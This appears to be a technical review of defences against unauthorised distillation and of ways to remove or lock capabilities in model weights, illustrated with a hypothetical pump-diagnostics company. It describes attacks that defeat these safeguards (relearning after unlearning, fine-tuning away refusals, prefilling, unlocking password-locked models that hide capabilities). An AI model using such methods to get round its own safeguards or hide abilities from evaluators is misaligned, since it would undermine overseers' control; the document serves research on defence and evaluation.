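A company that hosts its model can alter the answers so that they make poor training material, which might prevent copying. Alternatively, it can leave them useful for training but plant a pattern that will show up in any model trained on them, which only helps to detect copying afterwards. With either method, the answers must still serve honest customers. For example, when Norvane's customers ask why a pump has lost pressure, they need the correct diagnosis and an explanation that a technician can check.

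### Choosing words that teach badly

A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, tilted those probabilities towards tokens that would harm a student trained on them. The owner can't know which student a rival will use, so it estimates the harm on a stand-in, called the proxy student. In simplified form, the teacher picks token v with probability

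P(v) ∝ exp(log p(v | teacher) + λΔ(v))

where Δ(v) is the rise in the proxy's error on some chosen task after a small training step on v, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose the teacher has two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. If λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, their weights become 0.42 (0.7 × e^−0.5) and 0.49 (0.3 × e^0.5). The teacher now samples the second token about 54% of the time.

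Training the proxy on every possible token would take far too long. Savani's team instead made a copy of the proxy and nudged its weights slightly in the direction that increases its error fastest. The estimate is then

Δ(v) ≈ [log p(v | nudged proxy) − log p(v | proxy)] / ε

where ε is the size of the nudge. If the worsened copy likes a token more than the original proxy does, training on that token should push a student the wrong way. The calculation takes two extra runs of the proxy for each token the teacher writes.

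The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the proxy was a small Qwen model and the real student was a small Llama model. With the defence, the teacher could still reach 70% accuracy while producing text that left the student worse than before any training. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. But the same teacher scores about 90% on GSM8K without a defence, so the defence lowered its accuracy by roughly 20 points, and a similar loss would probably make Norvane's diagnostic service hard to sell.

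### Rewriting the explanation

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the teacher answer normally, then had a second model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrite its reasoning. To find the best rewriting instruction, they had a language model propose candidates and scored each one by how much it lowered the accuracy of proxy students trained on the rewritten reasoning. With the best instruction, student accuracy was below 20% on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. The students were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

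The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. This is a weakness of the experiment, because the rewriter was far larger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher. Anyone can download the rewriter, so a rival could have trained on its reasoning instead. A company protecting its strongest model has no stronger one to do the rewriting. Norvane would have a different problem, since a general-purpose rewriter may be less accurate about pumps than the model it is correcting.

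*Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by copying the teacher's final answer unchanged. A small language model first reduces the teacher's reasoning to an outline of steps and marks which steps depend on which. A simple program then merges neighbouring steps into larger blocks. Finally, the teacher rewrites the outline as prose, with instructions to omit intermediate details and use a dense, formal style. Li's team used the same teacher as Savani's team and compared the method with antidistillation sampling and with DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer.

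| Defence | GSM8K: teacher | GSM8K: Llama student (3B) | GSM8K: Qwen student (1.5B) | MATH: teacher | MATH: Qwen student (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 66.3% | 74.2% | 73.2% | 44.3% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 71.7% | 28.4% | 38.9% | 56.5% | 24.6% |
| DOGe | 91.8% | 61.9% | 72.8% | 73.5% | 41.0% |
| Answer-then-Edit | 90.7% | 19.0% | 11.2% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

The editing roughly doubled the time to produce an answer. An AI judge rated the edited explanations at most 6.2% less natural than the originals, while antidistillation sampling lowered the ratings by 27% to 47%.

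Text can sound natural and still be a bad explanation. A technician wants to read that the vibration is at twice the shaft speed, that this points to misalignment, and that the coupling is the place to look. Answer-then-Edit removes steps like these. It would suit a service whose customers want only the answer, but that service could omit the explanation altogether.

If a defence spoils the explanations but keeps the answers correct, a rival can still train on the answers. For example, if each of Norvane's answers names one of a few dozen faults, a rival can discard the explanations and train on the fault names.

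### Noise for suspicious accounts

Some services return a score for every possible answer, which can help a student model learn. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to these scores, but only for accounts that the provider's monitoring has flagged. It adds separate noise, with variance σ², to each raw score.

The same amount of noise can ruin one model and barely affect another. Caliber therefore compares it with S, the median gap between the model's two highest scores:

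v = σ²/S²

A curve fitted to test data then relates v to accuracy. The provider can choose a target accuracy for flagged accounts, say 75% of the model's normal accuracy, and read the required noise off the curve. On language models, the resulting accuracy was within about 1.4% of the target on average.

Suppose Norvane's model scores a seal fault at 4.0 and a bearing fault at 2.5, a gap of 1.5, which is also the model's median gap. At v = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 and puts the bearing fault ahead of the seal fault about 24% of the time.

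To test how the noise affects copying, the team trained small Qwen2.5 student models on the scores a larger Qwen2.5 teacher gave to 12,042 multiple-choice questions. The teacher's accuracy was 72.0% without noise, and 61.2% and 53.1% at the two noise levels below.

| Student's parameters | Before training | Exact scores | Noise, 85% target | Noise, 75% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 44.1% | 51.1% | 48.3% | 46.4% |
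| 1.5 billion | 59.0% | 62.1% | 60.0% | 58.6% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 62.9% |

At the 75% target, the two larger students gained nothing from the attack. The smallest still kept about a third of its gain.

A rival can ask the same question M times and average the scores, which cuts the variance of the noise to σ²/M. In a test on image classifiers, a copy trained on undefended outputs reached 60.5%. With noise, it reached 50.0% from one query per picture, 56.9% from four and 60.4% from sixteen. The provider can prevent this by always adding the same noise for the same input. With that change, sixteen queries per picture brought the copy to only 50.3%. But Wang's team concedes that an attacker could reword each question slightly and average those answers.

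Caliber would fit a version of Norvane's service that scores a fixed list of faults, but it does not yet cover free-form text. The main objection is that a customer flagged by mistake would, at the 75% target, lose a quarter of the model's accuracy without being told. Withholding scores would be safer for customers, but it did almost nothing to stop the copying of BERT.

### Nine defences under one protocol

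Each of these teams chose its own tests, so their results are hard to compare. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine versions of simpler defences using a single procedure. Jiang had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer 10,000 prompts, applied each defence to the stored answers, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on the results. The table below shows the strongest version of each defence. The last column gives the maths accuracy honest customers would get, calculated from the losses Jiang reports.

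| Defence | Student: maths | Student: programming | Student: conversation (out of 10) | Teacher: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

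Removing the reasoning was the only defence that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that code is different because a program contains its own solution, so a student can learn from it without any explanation.

The teacher's 12.6% is surprising, because deleting the working should not make a correct answer wrong. Jiang describes it as a consequence of destroying the reasoning, but it seems more likely that the deletion often removed the answer too, or left it in a form the grader couldn't recognise. In that case the student was also training on damaged answers, and its 31.4% makes hiding the reasoning look more effective than it would be.

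A second problem is that the main results leave out the student's scores before training, and Jiang chose a student that was already capable. If it learned little from the teacher, no defence could have taken much away. This might explain why making 30% of the answers wrong lowered the student's maths score by barely a point. The comparison is still a useful warning, since heavy paraphrasing and deliberate errors both hurt customers more than they hurt the student's maths.

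### What counts as breaking a defence

Making a student worse than it was at the start protects the defender no more than teaching it nothing, because the rival would notice, discard the student and go back to the model it started from. Wang's team makes this point about Caliber, and it also applies to the very low student scores in the rewriting experiments. How much a defence reduces the student's gain from its queries, which is Dai and Dong's measure, is therefore a better guide to its success than the student's final score.

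Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim of protection means little unless it specifies the attacker. They describe an attacker by how many queries it can make, how many different questions it has, and which features of the service it can use. Most earlier tests assumed an attacker that asks each question once and trains on whatever answer the service returns.

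The team repeated the antidistillation sampling experiment with 5,231 GSM8K problems and the same models, using only settings at which the teacher scored at least 70%. The defence often made the teacher repeat itself, so this time the attacker deleted the repeated passages before training the student. This required no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence, but it was enough to raise the student above its untrained level at every setting tested.

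Next they let the attacker ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings. At stronger settings, the student came close to full recovery when the attacker had as many attempts as an honest customer would need to get a correct answer. If each attempt had a 70% chance of being right, for example, an honest customer would need about 1.4 attempts per question. Because a defence that makes the service unreliable forces everyone to ask more often, the provider can't easily treat the extra queries as suspicious.

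The last change was to start every reply with the word "First". Some services allow this through prefilling, which lets users write the beginning of the model's reply. The change added about five points to the student's accuracy, and with enough queries it almost cancelled the defence at all the settings tested. DeepSeek's service offers prefilling, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

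Identifying wrong answers, one part of this attack, would be harder against Norvane. Libon's team could do it because GSM8K comes with an answer key. A rival with no failure reports often can't tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one, so it would have to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. It could still delete repetitive text without an answer key.

The results also don't show that the rewriting methods fail, because rewritten explanations contain no obvious rubbish to delete. Ma's team tried two adaptive attacks on its own rewriting method. One paraphrased the explanations before training and the other gave more weight to the most informative steps, and both made the student worse. But a competent attacker would drop a paraphraser that damages the text and try something else. The inversion method of Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov looks like a better attack,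 because it generates new reasoning from a question, a summary and an answer, and these defences keep the answers correct. Li's main experiments trained students on the edited text as it was. Libon's team cites concurrent work by Allouah and colleagues, in which a student that concentrated on the most instructive examples made antidistillation defences much less effective.

### Marks that a student inherits

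Detection aims to produce evidence that a student was trained on the teacher's outputs, rather than to make the student worse. It usually starts with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the teacher's text. At each step, a secret key and the last few tokens select a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the watermark slightly raises the probability that the teacher will choose a token from it. A student trained on enough of this text also becomes slightly more likely to choose green-list tokens.

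The owner can test for that preference with the key. If the green list is half the vocabulary, an innocent model should give green tokens about half the total probability. Let g be the average share that a suspect gives them across n different pieces of text. The probability that an innocent model would score at least g by chance is no more than

p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

If g is 0.52, 1,000 pieces of text give p = 0.45, which is not meaningful evidence, but 6,000 give p = 0.008. An owner who can download the suspect model can read the probabilities directly. If the suspect model is hosted, the owner has to sample a token for each piece of text, so the test could take thousands of queries.

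Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, made the mark easier for students to absorb. They adjust each token's score by a multiple of

q(v)(1 − L) if v is green, and −q(v)L if it is not

where q(v) is the probability that a proxy student gives to token v, and L is the total it gives to all green tokens. Plausible green tokens get most of the boost, while odd ones get almost none.

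The team tested 100 students trained on marked answers to GSM8K problems and 100 trained on unmarked ones. In the most realistic test, the students were hosted models of a different family from the proxy. The new method identified 55% of the marked students with no false alarms, compared with 24% for an ordinary green list. But the team chose the threshold after seeing the results, and no false alarms among 100 unmarked students is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The mark also reduced the teacher's accuracy to 67%, which is about as bad for customers as antidistillation sampling, though a weaker mark would reduce accuracy less and identify fewer copies.

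A provider could mark only the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, so that most customers receive unmarked text. A rival might then train on a mix of marked and unmarked text, and in tests the signal weakened as the marked share fell. Xu's team found that the new mark stayed stronger than the green list when student models were trained in other ways, including full fine-tuning. These tests changed how a student learned from the marked text, but did not include later training on clean text.

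Ma's team planted a specific association instead. The rewriter inserted a statement of the form "trigger = target" in 10% of the explanations, and the team later queried the student to check whether it had learned the association. The teacher's accuracy stayed at 91%.

| Student | Detected with 5 queries | Detected with 20 queries | False alarms, 5 and 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% and 2% |
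| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% and 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% and 0% |

These rates come from 100 rounds of questions to each model, so the false-alarm figures are weak evidence of how other innocent models would respond. The mark survived when the team paraphrased the explanations or deleted the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, and both attacks badly damaged the student's maths. However, the attacker in these tests did not know what the planted text looked like. Someone comparing thousands of Norvane's answers might notice the same irrelevant equation recurring. A technician might also notice the equation and could mistake it for a pressure setting.

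*Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) tests a more natural mark. Hidden instructions make the teacher model end some answers with a follow-up question about the user's situation, and student models trained on its answers learn to do the same. The team trained 63 small students from three model families on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then used an AI judge, checked against human readers, to count the follow-up questions.

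| Model | Teacher told to ask every time | Teacher told to ask in about a fifth of answers | No mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (Llama) | 90.9% | 17.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma student | 80.9% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| OLMo student | 73.6% | 32.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen student | 41.1% | 16.0% | 1.7% |

These are rates per answer, so an owner would need to question a suspect model several times. If an owner asked 50 questions and suspected any model that asked a follow-up question in at least four answers, the test would catch about 97% of the marked Qwen students in the last two columns and wrongly accuse about 1% of the unmarked ones. This assumes that answers are independent and that 1.7% is a fair rate for innocent models. The second assumption is more doubtful, because Yang's team deliberately started from base models without assistant training, and many finished assistants ask follow-up questions anyway.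 A real test would therefore need a much larger set of innocent models for comparison.

The mark partly survived paraphrasing the users' prompts. Rewording them reduced the teacher's rate from 90.9% to 60.4%, and the students trained on those answers kept 65% to 112% as much of the habit as the teacher did. Yang's team did not test paraphrasing the answers, which a rival would be more likely to do. A short script could delete every closing question before training. The team also tried a less obvious mark, advice phrased as a statement about the user's goal, but it appeared in only 7% to 12% of students' answers.

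In a study with 20 people, average ratings of the marked and unmarked conversations differed by no more than 0.22 points on a five-point scale. For Norvane, a follow-up question could improve the service, since asking whether a pump is running hot is part of a good diagnosis. But a more sensible question is also more likely to appear in the output of an honest competitor's model.

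## Tests of removing or locking capabilities in released weights

Watermarks and altered answers can't protect Norvane's cut-down public model, because users run it themselves and can retrain it. To keep users from getting the material about pressure-relief controls, Norvane could prevent the model from learning it, suppress it after training, or lock it in the weights and give selected customers a key. Researchers usually test these approaches by fine-tuning the weights and measuring how much of the capability returns.

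### Leaving the material out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training text. They had another language model list the technical terms in 24,453 papers on such topics. The strict version of the filter removed every document containing at least two of those terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and put many harmless ones back. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

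The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. The test is flawed because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The team dropped every question that other models could answer without being given the question text, and wrote a second version that never presents the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general ability.

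The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the dangerous-topic papers for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. They report substantial resistance throughout, and say that earlier safeguards had lasted less than a tenth as long. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of unwanted topics. It quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text that wasn't chosen to teach biology. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge.

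The team's four fine-tuning runs took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, even with 300 million tokens. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to put together, and that someone collecting truly dangerous material would also need expert help.

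Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the data is easy to find. They trained models that predict protein sequences, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, without any viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on others, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored even the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences for between $47 and $79, although it made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

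Norvane's rare-fault diagnosis is a better candidate for leaving out than relief-valve controls, because it is learned from private failure reports, while the controls appear in public manuals that anyone can use for fine-tuning. Norvane can't filter its base model's training data, because it downloads the model instead of training one.

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models each one with a paper's abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented the filtered models from using the abstracts, but no defence stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract. A user could likewise paste a valve manual into Norvane's prompt, although someone who already has the manual may not need much help from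 a model.

The researchers also tried training models on false information about dangerous biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This gave no clear advantage over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Models that other teams trained without toxic text did not consistently resist attempts to make them toxic, perhaps because producing toxic text requires no specialised facts.

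### Training against a subject from the start

Filtering always misses something, since ordinary text is full of passing references to medicine, biology or pumps. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, therefore used some of the removed documents as negative examples. Their models trained normally on the filtered text, but after every 50 steps they took one step in the direction that made them worse at predicting medical documents. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are

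θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(filtered text)  and  θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(medical text)

where θ is the weights, ℓ the prediction error, η the usual step size and c the strength of the suppression, set to 3 for the largest model.

The attacker then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted them as well as a model trained on everything. The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much each method raised the prediction error on ordinary text and on the correct answers to biology questions, compared with the model trained on everything.

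| Method | Added error, ordinary text | Added error, biology answers | PubMed tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out whole documents | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering out single medical words | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

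Suppression made the attacker's task twenty times larger, with little loss of performance on ordinary text. Its advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about threefold at 113 million parameters. But two million tokens is only the text of a few hundred research papers, and fine-tuning a small model on them takes very little computing.

The 100,000 tokens that undid plain filtering here seem inconsistent with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The most likely reason is that the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, while WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's results also suggest this explanation. They continued the attack on their largest model to about 16 million tokens, and it still did worse on medical exam questions than the model with document filtering alone.

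*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which introduced the method of filtering single words, acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses. It still argues that filtering is safer than anything applied after training, and suggests offering the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. Norvane might do much the same with its cut-down and hosted versions.

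### Suppressing what a model already knows

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model. RMU (third row of the table) pushes the model's internal representations of unwanted topics towards a random direction while keeping those of other topics steady. It takes far less compute than retraining from scratch, and Norvane could apply it to a base model it has downloaded.

One way to check whether knowledge has been removed from a model is to make the model forget 200 unrelated facts, retrain it on 100 of them and test it on the other 100. The retraining can't have taught it those other facts, so if it recovers them, they were still in the weights. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Deeb and Roger ran a test of this kind in 2024 and found recovery rates above 88% for the leading unlearning methods. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026),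 a survey, reports that fine-tuning a model unlearned with RMU restored most of its hazardous capabilities, even with as few as 10 examples unrelated to those capabilities.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a small controlled experiment in which a suppressed secret returned within one to three steps of training on it. The unedited model needed two steps, so the edits gave almost no protection against retraining. A simple classifier reading the edited model's internal activations could still detect the memorised secret perfectly.

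Newer methods do better against short attacks. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting its entries one by one. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten data, models treated this way reproduced less of the forgotten text than models given the usual updates, whichever unlearning method the researchers combined it with. The best of them stayed close to a model that had never been trained on the data. However, someone with the weights can retrain for longer or find more data.

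These results are hard to compare because the tests differ, as they do for defences that alter a model's outputs. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a common set of nine attacks, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model known to have had a published test of malicious fine-tuning before release. It adds that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

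### Passwords in the prompt

A developer may want only some customers to have a capability. The obvious approach is to train the model to use it only when the prompt contains a password.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether safety testers could find an ability that a model was hiding, so they hid some on purpose. For each problem x, the training data contained two examples:

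x → a weak answer  and  password + x + password → a strong answer

The weak answers came from a much smaller model. Without the password, a capable 7-billion-parameter programming model wrote code about as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model.

The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password. For programming and mathematics, a single worked example was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a page of code. Norvane's model, which picks one of a few dozen faults, might therefore take hundreds of examples to unlock if it returned only the name of the fault, and very few if it wrote out its reasoning.

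Fine-tuning a locked model on one branch of mathematics also restored its performance in the others, often even when each subject had its own password. If a model had separate passwords for seals and bearings, fine-tuning it on one might therefore unlock both. Attackers with no good answers to train on could often unlock a model too, if they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They had the model attempt many problems and rewarded its correct attempts. This worked unless the locked model almost never solved a problem.

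Most of these models had learned the skill before they were locked. The team also trained tiny models, locked from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions to lists of numbers. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, still a small number.

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed using a password for real access control. An authorised user puts the password, a string of 10 random tokens, in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. Training teaches the model to prefer answering restricted questions in detail when the password is present and refusing them when it isn't. With medicine as the restricted subject, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters made the right choice 99.8% of the time.

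The model also refused every restricted question when the team tried 30 wrong keys, 10 of each of three lengths, so it doesn't accept just any random string. The test is only weak evidence that the lock resists guessing, because Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹ 10-token keys and nobody would expect to find the right one in 30 attempts. Liu and colleagues report no attempt to fine-tune the lock away, although Greenblatt and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning works well against a similar design.

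The medical test has another weakness. GPT-4 graded the unlocked model's answers at 92.5 out of 100 and the original Llama 3 model's at 81.2. A lock on a customised model protects only what the customiser added, so anyone refused by the locked model could download the original and get most of the same help.

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *Locket*, do without a password. The provider hosts the model and checks who the customer is, then attaches a LoRA adapter for each feature the customer hasn't paid for. Each adapter makes the model refuse one kind of request, such as mathematics or database queries. Simply adding several adapters together makes the model refuse everything, so Locket limits their combined strength. If ΔW is the sum of the adapters' changes to a weight matrix and ‖ΔW‖ is the most that this sum can amplify any input, Locket shrinks ΔW until

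‖ΔW‖ ≤ τ · maxᵢ ‖ΔWᵢ‖

In one test, τ = 0.8 worked best. At this setting, if the strongest single adapter has a strength of 1 and the sum has a strength of 2.5, Locket multiplies the sum by 0.32, which reduces its strength to 0.8.

In tests by He and colleagues on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, features locked with Locket adapters scored zero and the others lost at most 7%. Automated attacks, which search for prompts that get round a refusal, succeeded at most 5% of the time. The same attacks succeeded between 88% and 97% of the time against password locks on one of these models, but only the Locket adapters had been trained to withstand attack.

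None of this applies to released weights, and He and colleagues don't suggest that it does. The lock is an extra file on the provider's server, and the model underneath has every feature, so anyone who had that model could run it without the adapters. Even if the provider merged the adapters into the weights, a customer could fine-tune the refusals away. He and colleagues acknowledge that this happens with earlier locks.

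### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali and colleagues lock capabilities using the order of a model's weights. Each of their Tiered Language Models is released as a single public file that works as an ordinary language model. Authorised users have a key, which is a list of weights to swap. Making the swaps produces a second model that contains the same numbers in a different order and has abilities the public one lacks.

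Suppose a model has four weights, (2, 5, 10, 1), and turns an input x into

y = w₃(w₁x + w₂) + w₄

For x = 1, the public model gives 10 × (2 + 5) + 1 = 71. The key swaps the first and third weights to give (10, 5, 2, 1), which changes the answer to 2 × (10 + 5) + 1 = 31. Someone without the key can read the four numbers but doesn't know which arrangement gives 31.

The real keys swap larger pieces. Some swaps exchange an attention head, one of several units in an attention layer, with a head in another layer. Others exchange two neurons from the layers between attention layers, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. The swapped pieces make up about 5% of the parameters.

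A developer can't add a second arrangement of the weights to a finished model, because each part has been trained to work with the parts around it. When the team randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer therefore has to train both arrangements together from the beginning.

Let S be the weights that the key moves and R the rest. Let θ be all the weights in their public order, K(θ) the same weights after the swaps, and ℓ the error in predicting text. In joint pretraining, both arrangements train on the same public text, and the gradients that change the two groups of weights are

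g(S) = ∇ₛ ℓ(K(θ); public text)

g(R) = ½ ∇ᵣ ℓ(θ; public text) + ½ ∇ᵣ ℓ(K(θ); public text)

Only the keyed model influences S, while both models influence R. The public model can't adjust the weights in S, so it learns to depend mainly on the other 95%. This makes it less sensitive to later changes in S.

In the second stage, private fine-tuning, the developer freezes R and trains only S, to minimise

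L(S) = ℓ(K(θ); private data) + β · KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The first term teaches the private material to the keyed model. The second is a penalty that stops the public model from drifting. Here p₀ is the public model's set of probabilities for the next token before fine-tuning and p is the set it gives now. The penalty, averaged over public text, is

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σᵥ p₀(v) log [p₀(v) / p(v)]

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. If the public model used to give two tokens 50% each and now gives them 60% and 40%, the penalty is 0.02. At 90% and 10% it is 0.51. El Feghali and colleagues set β to 0.1. A smaller value let the keyed model learn the private material better, but the public model drifted further.

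The penalty is necessary because private training can also change the public answer. In the toy model, if private training raises the first weight from 2 to 3, the keyed answer moves from 31 to 46, as intended, but the public answer also moves from 71 to 81.

### What the key unlocked, and what it cost

The researchers trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They fine-tuned the larger one on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed model steadily improved at Spanish and kept its English, while the public model didn't improve at Spanish. In a separate instruction-following test, the keyed model's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85%, and the public model's fell to about 15%, roughly what the team expected from a model with no instruction training.

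To teach the smaller model private facts, the team invented 400 people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary, and trained the keyed model on their biographies about 25 times over. Given three of a person's details, the keyed model could supply the fourth for all 400 people, while the public model could not do so for any of them.

A developer can also build several levels of access. In a version with three keys of 5% each, the first key unlocked German, adding the second also unlocked Turkish, and adding the third also unlocked Spanish. The public model's prediction error changed by less than 0.005 throughout.

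Training both arrangements at every step would double the compute needed for pretraining. Training the keyed one only at every twentieth step adds about 5%, and in the 180-million-parameter model it worked nearly as well. The public model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality, so the total overhead is probably closer to 11%.

For Norvane, the bigger cost is pretraining a model at all. It could ask a supplier for a tiered base model, but the key has to exist before pretraining starts, so the supplier would know it. Every other customer who fine-tuned the same base would have the key too.

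### How secure is the arrangement?

El Feghali and colleagues attacked their own model in three ways, each time trying to recover the invented biographies.

In the first test, the attacker had half of the biographies and fine-tuned the public model on them. The model memorised that half but got none of the other half right, even after 100 passes. Two comparison models that had not been trained on any of the biographies beforehand did the same. Unlearned models do badly on this kind of test, so this result counts in favour of the method.

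The test with invented salaries doesn't show that a locked skill would stay locked. One person's salary reveals nothing about another's, so an attacker who has half of the salaries can recover the other half only if the public model already contains them. With skills, each example helps with others. A few Spanish texts teach a model something about all Spanish texts, and a few diagnosed seal failures help it diagnose other seal failures. Greenblatt and colleagues locked general skills such as programming, and those came back after one example. El Feghali and colleagues contrast their result with that one, but they didn't try to recover the Spanish or the instruction-following. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the public side of the Spanish model and an ordinary English model on the same small Spanish dataset. If the first learned faster, the lock would be leaking. Even if both learned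 at the same speed, an attacker with enough Spanish text would end up with a model that knows Spanish.

The team next simulated an attacker who had part of the key. They applied random portions of it, with 100 attempts at each size, and recall stayed near zero until they applied more than 90% of the swaps. This is encouraging because a few correct guesses don't produce a few correct answers. But the complete key produces a model that is good at ordinary English, and the team doesn't report testing whether an attacker could detect correct swaps through small improvements in predicting English, which might appear long before the model recalled any biographies.

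A key made of swaps is much easier to break if an attacker can check the swaps one at a time. Suppose a key consists of 1,000 swaps among 2,000 known pieces. The number of ways to pair up all the pieces has nearly 2,900 digits, so an attacker can't try every complete key. But there are only about 2 million individual pairs, so an attacker who can tell when a single pair is correct could test them all.

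The third attack was meant to identify which pieces the key moves. Private training tends to leave the keyed neurons with smaller weights than their neighbours. A program given the number of pieces to look for, which picked those with the smallest weights, was right about 54% of the time, compared with about 5% for random picking. In the model with three keys, the best version of the attack was right about 41% of the time. Knowing which pieces move doesn't reveal how to pair them, but it greatly narrows the search.

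Comparing two files may be a much easier way to find the weights in S. Private fine-tuning changes only those weights and freezes the rest, so anyone who has the file from before that stage can subtract it from the released one to see which weights belong to S. Two releases that a developer fine-tuned from the same starting point would give the same information. El Feghali and colleagues looked only at the size of the weights in a single file and didn't test this, but it follows directly from the training method. A developer would have to keep the earlier file secret and be careful about publishing updates. If Norvane used a supplier's published base, anyone could download the earlier file for free.

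El Feghali and colleagues write at one point that the key behaves more like a cryptographic secret than a soft access control, but they say more carefully in their list of limitations that there is no cryptographic proof of security. With ordinary encryption, an attacker without the key sees what looks like random data. Here the attacker has a working model that contains all the private weights, can run it without limit and can measure anything inside it. The researchers list searching for the right swaps and analysing the model's activations among the attacks they have not tried.

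### Leaked keys and authorised users

A key for the 650-million-parameter model could in theory fit into about 13 kilobytes, compared with 11 megabytes for a LoRA adapter that does the same job. Its small size makes the key easy to send to customers but also easy to leak. Once it is public, anyone who has downloaded the weights can unlock them without another file.

Norvane couldn't then change the lock, because the key is built into the model from the start of pretraining. A new key would require training a new model, and the old key would still unlock the old file. SudoLM has the same problem with released weights. The SudoLM paper acknowledges that a single fixed key is inflexible and that a leak would expose the restricted knowledge. With Locket, the provider can cut off a customer by changing an account setting, because the customer never had the weights.

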